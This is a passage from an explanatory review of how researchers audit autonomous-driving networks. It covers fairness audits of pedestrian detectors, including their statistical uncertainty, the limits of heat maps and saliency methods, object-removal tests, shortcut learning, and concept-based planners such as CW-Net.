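The figures are mean average precision, and only those within a row are comparable because the datasets differ between rows. In each case, images found using the groups improved the detector more than ordinary images did.

A group of errors can be useful for retraining even if its description is wrong. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) objects that a language model can only guess why another model failed. It uses a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size", and then chooses its answer from those predictions alone. The method changes each predicted concept to see how much the answer changes, then groups errors that involve the same influential concepts.

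In one test, a model mistook some land birds photographed on water for water birds. The errors came from a lake combined with a wrong prediction of "medium size", which nearly always meant a water bird in the training data. The background alone does not explain them, because the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. On four image classification benchmarks, between 78% and 100% of the method's ten most typical examples belonged to the known failing group. None of the benchmarks involved driving, and the method requires a specially built model and images labelled with the facts the model should predict.

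### Which pattern matters?

Automatic ranking is not enough to decide which weakness to fix. HiBug2 ranks the groups with the worst average performance first, and Konforti and colleagues favour groups whose errors are consistent and whose members are similar. Neither ranking accounts for how dangerous an error is, even though missing a red light at a junction matters far more than drawing a poor box around a parked car.

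Gannamaneni and colleagues deal with this by having people choose the conditions before the search begins, for example from the safety documents that define where a vehicle may operate. A pretrained model labels every pedestrian for properties such as clothing colour, age and blur. The method then searches for combinations of these properties with high error rates.

Wrong labels make the differences look smaller than they are, so the researchers correct for them. Suppose the detector misses 30% of the pedestrians labelled "blurred" and 10% of those labelled "sharp". People check a sample and find that the "blurred" labels are right 80% of the time and the "sharp" labels 90%. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the detector's mistakes, the true miss rate for blurred pedestrians is (0.3 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 + 0.9 − 1), or about 36%.

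On celebrity portraits, which have correct labels, the method's top seven groups included all six of the worst groups. The corrected error rates were less accurate. For people with hats and no beard, the estimate was 69% and the true rate was 51%. On a driving dataset, the detector missed about 22% of pedestrians in the worst of the top five groups, compared with about 6% of pedestrians overall. That group made up 14% of the pedestrians tested.

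The search can find only weaknesses linked to conditions that somebody listed in advance. It would have missed clothing colour, which kept appearing among the weaknesses of two of the models tested, if nobody had put it on the list.

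## Checking whether pedestrian detectors miss some people more than others

A fairness audit starts with groups that researchers choose to compare, such as children and adults, whereas the tools in the traffic light case look for groups of errors that nobody has labelled. The researchers label the people in a set of test images and calculate the share of each group that a detector misses. They usually publish the result as a bar chart or a shaded table. Researchers have to measure a trained network's bias because the network has no readable rule like the crosswalk rule that investigators could find in the Tempe car's design.

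### An early test of skin tone

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compares how well detectors find people with lighter and darker skin in BDD100K, a collection of American street images. The researchers sorted people into these two groups using the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors designed to predict how easily skin burns. Even the same annotator sometimes labelled a small picture differently on different occasions, so the researchers kept only people whose bounding box covered at least 10,000 pixels. This left 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin in the main test.

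The result depended on how closely a detector's box had to match the true one. For example, a box that covers 70% of a person's true box and nothing else counts as correct if the test requires 50% overlap, but wrong if it requires 75%.

| Overlap required | Average precision, lighter skin | Average precision, darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| 75% | 67.1% | 55.9% |

These figures are averages over eight detectors. The detectors found people in both groups about equally well but drew less exact boxes around those with darker skin. A rough box would still show that somebody was there, but it could give the car the wrong position.

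Wilson and colleagues calculated that, with only 100 people, one detector's score for darker skin could be off by 17 points, which is more than the gap. Confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 people with lighter skin and 4,000 with darker skin. All eight detectors showed the gap under the stricter rule, but an unrepresentative sample would have skewed all eight results. The researchers also found the pattern in the larger set of training images, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

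### Eight detectors and 20,115 people

In *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger audit, using 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States. Two annotators judged each pedestrian's gender and whether the person was a child or an adult, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. This gave 16,070 gender labels and 20,115 age labels. The 3,513 skin-tone labels already existed for BDD100K, and their numbers match those for the training images that Wilson and colleagues had labelled.

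The researchers tested four general object detectors (YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN) and four built for pedestrians (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet). They counted a person as missed if no predicted box overlapped the person's labelled box by more than 50%. A group's miss rate is the share of its labelled people who were missed, and the gap is the difference between two groups' miss rates. False alarms don't affect these measures, because a box with no person in it can't be assigned to an age or gender group.

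One finding changed between the first preprint and the revised study, which a journal published as *Bias behind the Wheel*.

| Group with more misses in the preprint | Gap in the preprint | Gap after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 19.67 points | 20.14 points |
| Women | 1.10 points | 1.19 points |
| People with darker skin | 7.52 points | 0.44 points, in the other direction |
| Children, by day | 22.05 points | 22.45 points |
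| Children, at night | 26.63 points | 25.48 points |

King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) had already publicised the skin-tone gap and attributed it to training images that contain more people with light skin. The Argument's *No, Waymos aren't racist* (May 2026) traces a recent magazine claim to the preprint and notes that the journal version has miss rates of 30.15% for lighter skin and 29.71% for darker skin. The article suggests that the researchers had adopted a better image configuration.

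In the preprint's table, YOLOX had a skin-tone gap of 30.7 points and RetinaNet one of 28.0, while the other six detectors averaged 0.2. YOLOX and RetinaNet also missed exactly the same share of people with darker skin, 38.78%. Faster R-CNN came from the same software library as RetinaNet and used the same type of network to extract features, but it missed only 4.31% of people with darker skin, compared with 6.72% of people with lighter skin. This pattern looks more like a fault in the set-up than a bias common to pedestrian detectors, and readers could not see it from the average alone.

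The Argument concludes that early algorithms were worse at detecting people with darker skin and then improved. The two studies are weak evidence for this, because Wilson and colleagues had also found almost no gap in 2019 when 50% overlap was enough to count as a detection. Li and colleagues used the same rule, so their result is little help in judging whether detectors still draw boxes less exactly around people with darker skin.

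The evidence for an age gap is much stronger. In the preprint, every detector missed more children than adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The size of the gap depends on how you express it. CSP missed 37.7% of adults and 50.4% of children, or 1.3 times the adult rate. Faster R-CNN missed 6.9% of adults and 28.3% of children, or four times the adult rate, but a child would still be much safer with it because it missed far fewer children than CSP.

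### How certain is a gap of 20 points?

Suppose a detector misses 200 of 1,000 adults and 40 of 100 children. The miss rates are 20% and 40%, so the gap is 20 points. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to sampling, is:

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 1,000 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.051, or 5.1 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from roughly 10 to 30 points. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small sample of children. With 10,000 adults instead of 1,000, the interval would still extend about 10 points each way. With 400 children instead of 100, it would extend about 5 points each way. A chart that gives only the total number of people tested can therefore make the result look far more precise than it is.

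Li and colleagues' data included 19,524 adults but only 591 children. That is enough children to estimate the overall age gap to within about 4 points at most, but too few for some of the conditions they examined. The night images contain about 70 children, so the children's miss rate at night is uncertain by about 11 points, and the rise in the age gap from 22.45 points by day to 25.48 at night could easily be due to chance.

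The evidence on rain is weaker. The preprint reports that rain has only a minor effect on fairness, but every detector's miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the group had only 20 children. Missing one more child would raise the rate by 5 points, and the margin of error is more than 20 points each way. The preprint could therefore have missed a large effect of rain on the age gap.

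Running many comparisons causes the opposite problem. Five sets of results (overall, day, night, dry and rainy), eight detectors and three attributes make 120 comparisons. Li and colleagues called a difference significant if its p-value was below 0.05, meaning that a gap at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time if the groups were equally easy to detect. Even if there were no bias, about six of the 120 comparisons would count as significant. The preprint shades significant results in its tables, which draws readers' attention to any that arose by chance.

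The Argument suggests that the reported bias against women at night may be one of these. In the preprint, women and men had almost equal miss rates by day, but at night the miss rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for women. All eight detectors missed women more often at night, and six of the differences were significant. But the detectors were tested on the same people, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than eight separate tests would be. The gender gap also changes direction with the choice of images. In the comparison of dry and rainy weather, the detectors missed more men than women in both, probably because the annotators had left out the nearly one-third of images whose weather they could not determine. Testing the detectors on new night images would be the best way to settle the question.

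Very large samples need a different safeguard. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. If two halves of such a sample had miss rates of 20.0% and 20.5%, the difference would be highly significant and almost meaningless. They therefore also report Cohen's h, which measures the size of a difference independently of the number of people:

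h = 2 × (arcsin √first miss rate − arcsin √second miss rate)

It is 0.44 for miss rates of 40% and 20%, and about 0.01 for 20.5% and 20.0%.

Their results also depend heavily on the confidence threshold, which is the minimum confidence a detector's box needs to count. ALFNet missed 7% of pedestrians with no threshold and 61% with a threshold of 0.75. A hidden right shoulder raised its miss rate by 5.6 percentage points with no threshold and by 15.1 with a threshold of 0.25. Charts of the same detector can show very different gaps in miss rate if they use different thresholds.

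### Other explanations for the gap

#### Size and distance

Children are smaller than adults, and detectors struggle with small objects. Li and colleagues' preprint shows that both children and missed pedestrians tend to have smaller bounding boxes, but it does not compare children with adults who appear the same size in the image, so size could explain all of the age gap or only part of it. The detector misses the children either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. A sharper camera would help if the cause is size, and more pictures of children would help if the network has not learned their proportions.

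Matching people by their height in the image pairs children with adults who are farther from the car. For example, a 1.2 m child at 20 m looks as tall as a 1.8 m adult at 30 m, but missing the child leaves less time to brake. This comparison suits an engineer looking for the cause of a disparity. Comparing people at the same distance makes the child smaller in the image, but it better reflects the risk on the road.

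Li and colleagues labelled only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall. The 1.2 m child drops below that height at two-thirds of the distance at which the adult does, so the audit leaves out many of the children who are hardest to detect. It may therefore understate the gap in detection between children and adults at equal distance.

Wilson and colleagues partly controlled for size by keeping only large pedestrians, and still found the gap in box accuracy. Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their comparisons on pedestrians at least 110 pixels tall to check whether the differences between poses came only from small, distant pedestrians.

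#### Occlusion and pose

Children might also be missed more often because parked cars hide them. Li and colleagues limited this effect by labelling only people who were fully or mostly visible. When Wilson and colleagues excluded partly hidden people and ran their test again, the skin-tone gap at 75% overlap rose from 11.2 to 12.5 points, so occlusion does not explain that gap.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured occlusion joint by joint. For Cascade R-CNN at a confidence threshold of 0.5, a hidden right knee raised the miss rate by 9.6 points and a hidden right shoulder by 7.6. Across the detectors, hiding the lower body, as a low wall or a parked car's bonnet would, impaired detection more than hiding the upper body or head.

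They also found that detectors missed more people who had their legs together, had straight elbows or were seen from the side. The side view matters most for braking, because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it. If one age or gender group crosses the road more often in an audit's test images, pose could cause part of the gap in miss rates.

#### Darkness

Li and colleagues compared groups separately by day and by night so that differences in lighting wouldn't create a gap. They found a large age gap in both. Wilson and colleagues found that the skin-tone gap in daylight was about the same as overall. The gap reversed at night, but the night images had only 15 people with darker skin.

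#### Labelling errors

Li and colleagues' annotators agreed well on age, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) between 0.83 and 0.93. But they could still have made the same mistakes. If they had mistaken just 1% of the adults for children, those 195 people would make up a third of the "child" group. Random mistakes of this kind would shrink the measured gap between children and adults. But if annotators tended to mistake small, blurred adults for children, the gap would grow, because those adults are hard to detect.

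### Do the gaps carry over to robotaxis?

All these studies tested research detectors on single camera images. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, objected to the 2023 preprint on these grounds. Its spokesperson Sandy Karp said in Government Technology's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color* that the cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras. The Argument adds that neither lidar nor radar depends on skin colour, but accepts that children will still be harder to detect because they are smaller. It also notes that Tesla relies on cameras alone, so a bias in camera detection would matter more in its cars.

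The objection is a good reason not to apply a miss rate from these studies directly to a Waymo car. It doesn't show that the gap disappears, since a smaller body also returns fewer laser points. When King's College London announced the preprint, Jie Zhang, one of its researchers, said carmakers don't release details of their detection software, but that "we can be quite sure" they have the same problems of bias, because they usually build on the same open-source systems. Zhang inferred this without being able to test that software, and the preprint's skin-tone gap, which prompted much of the concern, has since vanished.

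Crash records offer a more direct check. According to Waymo's own statistics, cited in The Argument, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer for pedestrians in general, but the figure is not broken down by age or skin tone. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 pedestrians, including 10 children, and the robotaxis injured 8, including 4 children. Children's share of the injuries would have risen from 10% to 50%, even though 60% fewer children were hurt.

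Detecting a child does not ensure that a car will avoid them. In 2023 The Intercept obtained internal documents about the difficulties that cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had with children. These cars also carried lidar and radar. According to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*, the software in one test recognised a child-sized dummy, but the car still hit it at 28 mph. An audit of miss rates would have counted this test as a success because the software detected the dummy. InsideEVs' *Cruise's Troubles Continue* quotes a document warning that the cars "may not exercise additional care around children". In Newsio's *Cruise robotaxis in crisis* (2023), Cruise responded that its cars had been in no on-road collisions with children and that it had since improved on an estimated risk of one collision in 300 million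 miles.

Newer research has not settled the question. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used only camera images. The Argument doubts that good modern systems still have racial disparities, but *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) found notably lower detection performance for Black people's faces in a set of 16,256 images. Leaving Black people out of the training data also widened the disparity more than leaving out any other group. These results may not apply to pedestrian detection, because skin fills most of a picture of a face but little of a picture of a clothed pedestrian.

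A robotaxi company could check whether its cars miss pedestrians of some ages more than others by labelling a sample of pedestrians in its own logs by age and comparing the miss rates of the camera, the lidar and the combined system at equal distances. In 2026 NHTSA asked Waymo for documents on how its cars detect and classify children and groups of children, as part of an inquiry that also covered school zones. The space under that request is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

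## Heat maps of what a driving network responds to

An end-to-end model that outputs only a steering angle produces no list of detected pedestrians to audit. Engineers usually show what such a network responds to with a heat map (or saliency map), which is meant to colour the parts of the camera image that mattered most for the output. A bright area over a pedestrian suggests, but does not prove, that the car is reacting to the pedestrian.

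### PilotNet's highlighted lane markings

PilotNet, an experimental NVIDIA network, learned to steer from single camera images, each paired with how a human driver steered. Its five convolutional layers scan the image with small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that shows where in the image the filter responded. Three more layers turn the feature maps into one number, the inverse of the turning radius.

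Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, describe the method NVIDIA developed to debug such networks:

1. Average the feature maps in each convolutional layer, so that each layer has one grid.
2. Enlarge the deepest grid to the size of the one before it, and multiply the two point by point.
3. Repeat this with the result until it is as large as the camera image, then rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

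Deep layers contain less irrelevant detail, while shallow layers give sharper positions, so a heat map can combine them by multiplying their activations. Suppose tree bark has an activation of 0.9 in a shallow layer and 0.1 in a deep one, while a lane marking has 0.6 and 0.8. The products are 0.09 for the bark and 0.48 for the lane marking, so the lane marking stands out on the map. Computing a map this way took 2.0 ms, compared with 24.6 ms for an established method that traces the output back through the network.

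That was fast enough for a live monitor in NVIDIA's test car. Maps in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) highlight lane markings and the bases of cars but not a crosswalk line. On a road without markings, the map highlights the parked cars along the edge.

They also tested whether the highlighted regions controlled the steering. In 200 images, they shifted those regions and a 30-pixel margin around them sideways, leaving the rest in place. This changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. The test is good evidence that the highlighted regions together control the steering, but weaker evidence about any one object, because all the highlighted objects moved at once.

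The map would be much less convincing without this test. VisualBackProp uses only the convolutional layers, not the three layers that calculate the steering from the convolutional output. Randomising the weights in those three layers would make the steering useless but leave the heat map unchanged.

According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), PilotNet later produced a path and lane boundaries, and a monitor showed safety operators the planned path.

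### Gradients, attention and removal

A gradient measures how much the output would change if one pixel changed slightly. If the output were 3 × (pixel A) + 0.5 × (pixel B), the gradients would be 3 and 0.5, and pixel A would be brighter on the map. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, works on the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on of the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient over each feature map to get a weight α, then calculates:

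heat map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Engineers can calculate a gradient for a particular output, such as "stop", which they cannot do with VisualBackProp. But a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the picture, such as making a pedestrian's coat slightly brighter, which is very different from removing the pedestrian.

Engineers can also make heat maps from the attention weights of transformers, the type of network behind most current vision-language-action models. A transformer splits its input into pieces, and the attention weights set how much information each piece receives from the others. Engineers can read these weights from any run, but later layers may ignore the information passed on. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) compares the attention on objects with their effect on a transformer-based planner's driving in more than 80,000 synthetic scenes. It finds that attention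 correlates with an object's relevance but does not measure its causal effect.

To measure that effect directly, engineers can remove the object and run the network again. If o is the original scene and o′ is the same scene without the object, the object's effect on braking is:

ΔP(brake) = P(brake | o) − P(brake | o′)

A positive result means the object made braking more likely. In an example with invented probabilities, a car is approaching a red light with a pedestrian in the road and a van parked nearby.

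| Scene | P(brake) | Effect of what was removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.95 | |
| Without the van | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Without the pedestrian | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Without the red light | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Without the pedestrian and the red light | 0.10 | 0.85 |

If a pedestrian and a red light are each enough to make the car brake, removing only one of them from the image barely changes the network's output. A heat map based on single removals would therefore leave both almost dark. Engineers have to remove them together to find out how much they matter.

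An intervention can also seem to have no effect because it never reached the part of the model being tested. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) describes changing the attention weights in Alpamayo-R1, an NVIDIA model that writes out its reasoning and plans a path. The written reasoning did not change. An audit found that the altered weights had reached only the part of the model that produces the path, so the experiment had not tested their effect on the reasoning.

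### Heat maps of networks with random weights

A heat map that explains what a network has learned should change if someone destroys what it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing an image classifier's weights with random numbers, from the output back to the input. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the maps stayed the same for Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network.

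Other methods gave mixed results. Some multiply the gradient by the image, so the outline of a bird remained visible even after the researchers had randomised many layers. The map's values had changed, including which pixels counted for or against the answer, but a person looking at the picture could easily have missed this.

The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, and these networks memorised more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. For a handwritten digit, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced very similar pictures.

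*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the original test depend on the task. It uses images with two objects, only one of which determines the answer. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. A method that failed the original test may therefore still be useful for street scenes, which contain many objects. Engineers would do better to repeat the test on their own network than to rely on a published list of methods that passed.

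Passing these tests also proves little. In *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) note that Grad-CAM passes them and conclude that it provides "true interpretability". Their network chooses an action and names reasons for it. In one rainy scene, the map highlights an obstacle on the left and the network correctly names it but still chooses "turn left". Their maps also give equal weight to the gradients for actions and reasons, so a region could be bright because it affected the stated reason rather than the action.

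### Checking explanations of game-playing agents

Researchers often use a heat map to explain an agent's whole strategy. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 such claims in 11 papers about agents that learn by trial and error, mostly in video games. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

Researchers tested three explanations of agents' behaviour drawn from heat maps, using versions of Atari games in which they could move objects or change the score. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The heat map was bright around a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim there. When the researchers moved the gap sideways or mirrored the scene, the bright patch did not reliably follow. This weakens the map as evidence that the agent was aiming at the gap. It doesn't show that the agent never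 aimed there, because the researchers measured the map and not where the ball went.

In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the heat map as the player's figure. The researchers changed the score during play, for example by setting it to random numbers. The agent earned fewer points, usually because it died early, but the brightness of the score on the map hardly changed. An engineer comparing the maps would not have known that the agent was playing worse.

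Enemies also seemed to grow brighter as they approached the player, but people had apparently seen the pattern they expected. Measurements showed little or no relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its brightness, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect.

### The dashboard brake light

Driving networks that learn by copying people are prone to shortcuts. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera image that includes a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict braking very well from the light alone. On the road, it would fail to brake, because the light comes on only after it has braked. A network given images without the dashboard has less information but has to respond to what is ahead, such as a pedestrian.

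The brake light example is hypothetical, but de Haan and colleagues created the same problem in Atari games by printing the player's previous action on the screen. In Pong, the network with this extra information predicted the expert's moves better on unseen recordings but scored fewer points when it played.

They also cite an earlier experiment in the video game GTA V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted human driving better than one that did not, but it drove worse.

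| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

Their remedy is to train one network that can work with any combination of its inputs hidden. They then let it act with different inputs hidden and use the results to work out which inputs it should rely on. Alternatively, they let a mixture of these versions of the network act, then ask an expert what to do in the situations where the versions disagree most.

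A heat map could help show that the network relies on the brake light, since the dashboard would have an obvious bright spot. But the light and the pedestrian often appear together, so the map might highlight both. An engineer could separate their effects by editing only the light out of the image. If the braking probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the network was relying on the light.

A heat map of the camera image cannot show shortcuts that don't use the image. *Driving on Memory* (2026) recounts that planners given only the car's own motion and a navigation command, without camera images, scored competitively on an older test. A planner with a camera can also rely on the car's speed, and its heat map will still highlight some part of the street. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes this reliance to designs that mix the car's speed into the scene data too early,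 and proposes processing the two separately first. Newer tests leave out many of the easy scenes that rewarded this shortcut, but *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes shortcut learning as an open challenge.

### Erasing objects from real street images

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) studied how removing objects from street scenes changes the path planned by Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA. They chose 210 scenes from nuScenes, found the objects in each with a detector, and erased one object at a time, using an image generator to fill the gap with plausible background. This gave 3,062 edited images. For each one, they measured the distance in metres between the model's mean path with the object and its mean path without it, averaged over the points along the paths.

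| Erased object | Number | Average shift in path |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m |

Traffic lights had a large effect for their size. The researchers could identify the colour of 119 lights. Erasing a red one shifted the path by 0.76 m on average, and erasing a green one shifted it by 0.23 m.

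The rankings of individual objects were stranger. A pedestrian who had already crossed could rank above one stepping into the car's path, and in one scene the top-ranked object was something the detector had labelled a tennis racket. The rankings were also unstable. Alpamayo's paths are partly random, so the researchers ran the analysis three times. Only 39.7% of the top three objects stayed in the top three, and 5.7% of all objects kept the same rank. With about 15 objects per scene, random rankings would probably have kept no more than 20% in the top three, so the results contain some signal but are very noisy.

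Panda and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the scene as a whole, combining cues such as a pedestrian and two red lights. That is plausible, and removing one cue at a time would not reveal it. But they also point out that 49.3% of removals brought the model's best path closer to the one the human driver took. The share would also be about half if the shifts in path were mostly noise.

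Panda and colleagues don't report erasing an empty patch of road of the same size, which would help to separate these explanations. That comparison would also show how much of the effect of erasing a bus comes from repainting a large part of the picture. The top-ranked objects averaged about 38,700 pixels, compared with about 13,900 for the second-ranked ones. The model was also given a single still image with its other cameras blanked out, so it may respond differently in normal use.

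Their dashboard shows the instability, which a heat map from one run would not show. It lists the objects in a scene in order of influence, colours them on the image, and uses arrows to mark which have moved up or down the list since the previous run.

A shift in the path is also not necessarily a safe response. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) edited 246 scenes with a pedestrian near the car and compared the paths that several driving models planned. When the pedestrian was on the planned path, only 1.9% of the responses were genuine avoidance. For every model, the pedestrian's presence changed the median clearance by at most 3 cm. The models planned from recorded moments and did not drive on, so they could not correct their paths later.

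Researchers can test a model's written reasons in the same way. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) proposes removing the object that the text names, then checking whether the text and the path change. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced the text instead. In a single scene with a green light, five different rationales made no measurable difference to the path of AlpaMayo-1.5, a later version of the model.

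### Reactions to road users that no camera can see

Removing an object is cleaner in a simulator, which can redraw the scene exactly as it would look without the object. In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare two driving policies, which are networks that choose a car's actions. One, named Alberti, received images from four simulated cameras. The other received privileged data, meaning the exact positions and speeds of nearby road users, including hidden ones. Each learned by driving among copies of itself.

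The researchers removed nearby road users one at a time, about 88,000 times in 16 scenes. They measured how much each removal changed the probability of braking (using the formula above) and the policy's estimate of its future reward. They grouped the results by how much of each road user was hidden from view.

Alberti's responses shrank as more of the road user was hidden. They inevitably reached zero when the road user was fully hidden, because removing it then leaves the camera images unchanged. The privileged policy kept reacting to road users that no camera on the car could have seen, which is a more informative result.

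In another test, the researchers moved a pedestrian along a path that passed behind a vehicle. Alberti's braking response rose as the pedestrian came into view, peaked at about 20 m, and faded when the vehicle hid the pedestrian again. The privileged policy's response kept varying while the pedestrian was hidden.

These probes measure a policy's reaction at a single moment, so Yin and colleagues also had both policies drive towards blind corners hundreds of times from the same starting points. Alberti approached more slowly, whether or not a car was hidden round the corner. The privileged policy sped up when the road round the corner was empty. Once a hidden car became visible, both slowed at similar rates, so Alberti's extra margin came from its slower approach.

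Engineers often train a camera policy to copy a privileged one, which has access to information the camera cannot capture. Yin and colleagues expect the copy to inherit reactions to things it cannot see, although they did not test this. It might learn to rely on whatever visible cue happened to accompany a hidden car, which would be another shortcut.

Although Alberti responded only to visible road users, it drove worse than the privileged policy in medium traffic on the maps used in training. It caused a collision in 6.0% of drives, compared with 4.3% for the privileged policy, and ran a red light in 5.8%, compared with 0.9%. On road layouts taken from Waymo's recordings, Alberti had the lower collision rate, at 0.6% of drives compared with 1.5%. All the images were simple coloured shapes, so the results may not apply to images from real cameras. The 88,000 removals also came from only 16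 scenes, a small sample of traffic situations.

### From a bright patch to a tested explanation

A gradient map that changes when someone randomises the network can show that the output is sensitive to small changes in part of one image. That is enough to suspect that the network relies on a dashboard light, or to choose which objects to remove first. Choosing this way saves time, because removal needs a separate run for every object and many more for combinations. A map of a single internal feature can be useful in the same way.

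"The car braked for the pedestrian" implies that the car would have been less likely to brake without the pedestrian, so testing the claim requires an intervention. Atrey and colleagues recommend writing such a claim in three parts: what is bright on the heat map, what the network has supposedly learned from it, and what behaviour should follow. Here, the pedestrian is bright, the network has supposedly learned to recognise people in the road, and it should brake for them. An engineer can then predict that removing the pedestrian will make braking less likely, but repainting an equally large patch of empty road will not. Braking should remain likely if the pedestrian wears different clothes or stands elsewhere in the lane.

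If the car still brakes without the pedestrian, the engineer should also remove the other reasons to stop before concluding that the network ignored the pedestrian. If braking becomes less likely, the result holds for that scene, and the engineer needs to test many more scenes to show that the car brakes for pedestrians in general.

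## Naming the concepts a robotaxi's planner acts on

An engineer who sees a bright patch on a heat map still has to test whether it affected the decision. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional tried to avoid some of that testing by rebuilding the last part of a planner. With their method, CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), the planner chooses a path using only its scores for concepts, which are facts a person can name, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". A screen in the car shows the scores to the driver. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) described the method and its first tests in a preprint, and Nature published the study in September 2026.

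### A planner that scores candidate paths

The planner is a neural network inside a modular system. It receives a description of the scene, s, which contains the car, the other road users, the map and the route. It then works in four steps:

1. A scene encoder, H, compresses the description into a set of activations, h.
2. A trajectory generator, G, proposes k candidate paths, τ₁ to τₖ.
3. A second encoder, E, combines the scene with each path in turn and produces activations zᵢ for path τᵢ.
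4. A reward layer, R, converts zᵢ into a single number, rᵢ, which estimates how closely the path resembles what a human would drive.

The car follows the path with the highest reward:

τ̂ = the τᵢ with the highest rᵢ, where rᵢ = R(E(h, τᵢ))

Motional trained this planner on 80 hours of expert driving with inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward from examples of good behaviour so that engineers don't have to write one. The trained planner is hard to interpret because its activations have no labels, and an engineer can't tell from a reward of 2.5 why one path scored higher than another.

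CW-Net replaces the reward layer with two new parts. A concept classifier, C, turns each path's activations into one score per concept, cᵢ. A new reward layer, R′, then calculates the reward from those scores and nothing else:

r′ᵢ = R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

The researchers froze H, G and E, so training changed only the classifier and the new reward layer. The classifier learned to match labels for the type of scene. The new reward layer learned to pick the same path as the original planner, with a penalty that grew when it favoured a different one. MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* puts the labelled dataset at 130 million examples, with several concepts labelled in each scene.

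This example uses invented numbers to show how a planner might choose between two paths using two concepts. The reward is 0.8 times the first score plus 0.2 times the second. The percentages are the same scores converted into probabilities.

| Path | "Approaching stopped vehicle" | "Close to another vehicle" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3.0 (95%) | 0.5 (62%) | 2.5 |
| Continue | 1.0 (73%) | 0.5 (62%) | 0.9 |

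When the car stops, the driver sees two percentages for the chosen path, 95% and 62%. "Close to another vehicle" had no effect on the choice because its score was the same for both paths, but the driver cannot know that without seeing the rejected path's scores. A concept with a high percentage on the screen is therefore only a possible reason for the car's behaviour.

### Driving as before, with many wrong labels

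Kenny and colleagues tested the planner on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark, in simulations where the car follows its own plans and the scene develops from there. The original planner was competitive with the top entries in the nuPlan challenge, though slightly weak at starting from a stop. Adding CW-Net changed every driving measure by less than 1%.

This is roughly to be expected, since CW-Net chooses from the same candidate paths as the original planner and learned to copy its choices. It does mean that the explanations barely reduce driving quality. However, two planners can pick the same path through different calculations, so the concepts explain CW-Net's choices and not necessarily the original planner's. An engineer debugging the original planner at a given moment would at least have to check that both planners chose the same path then.

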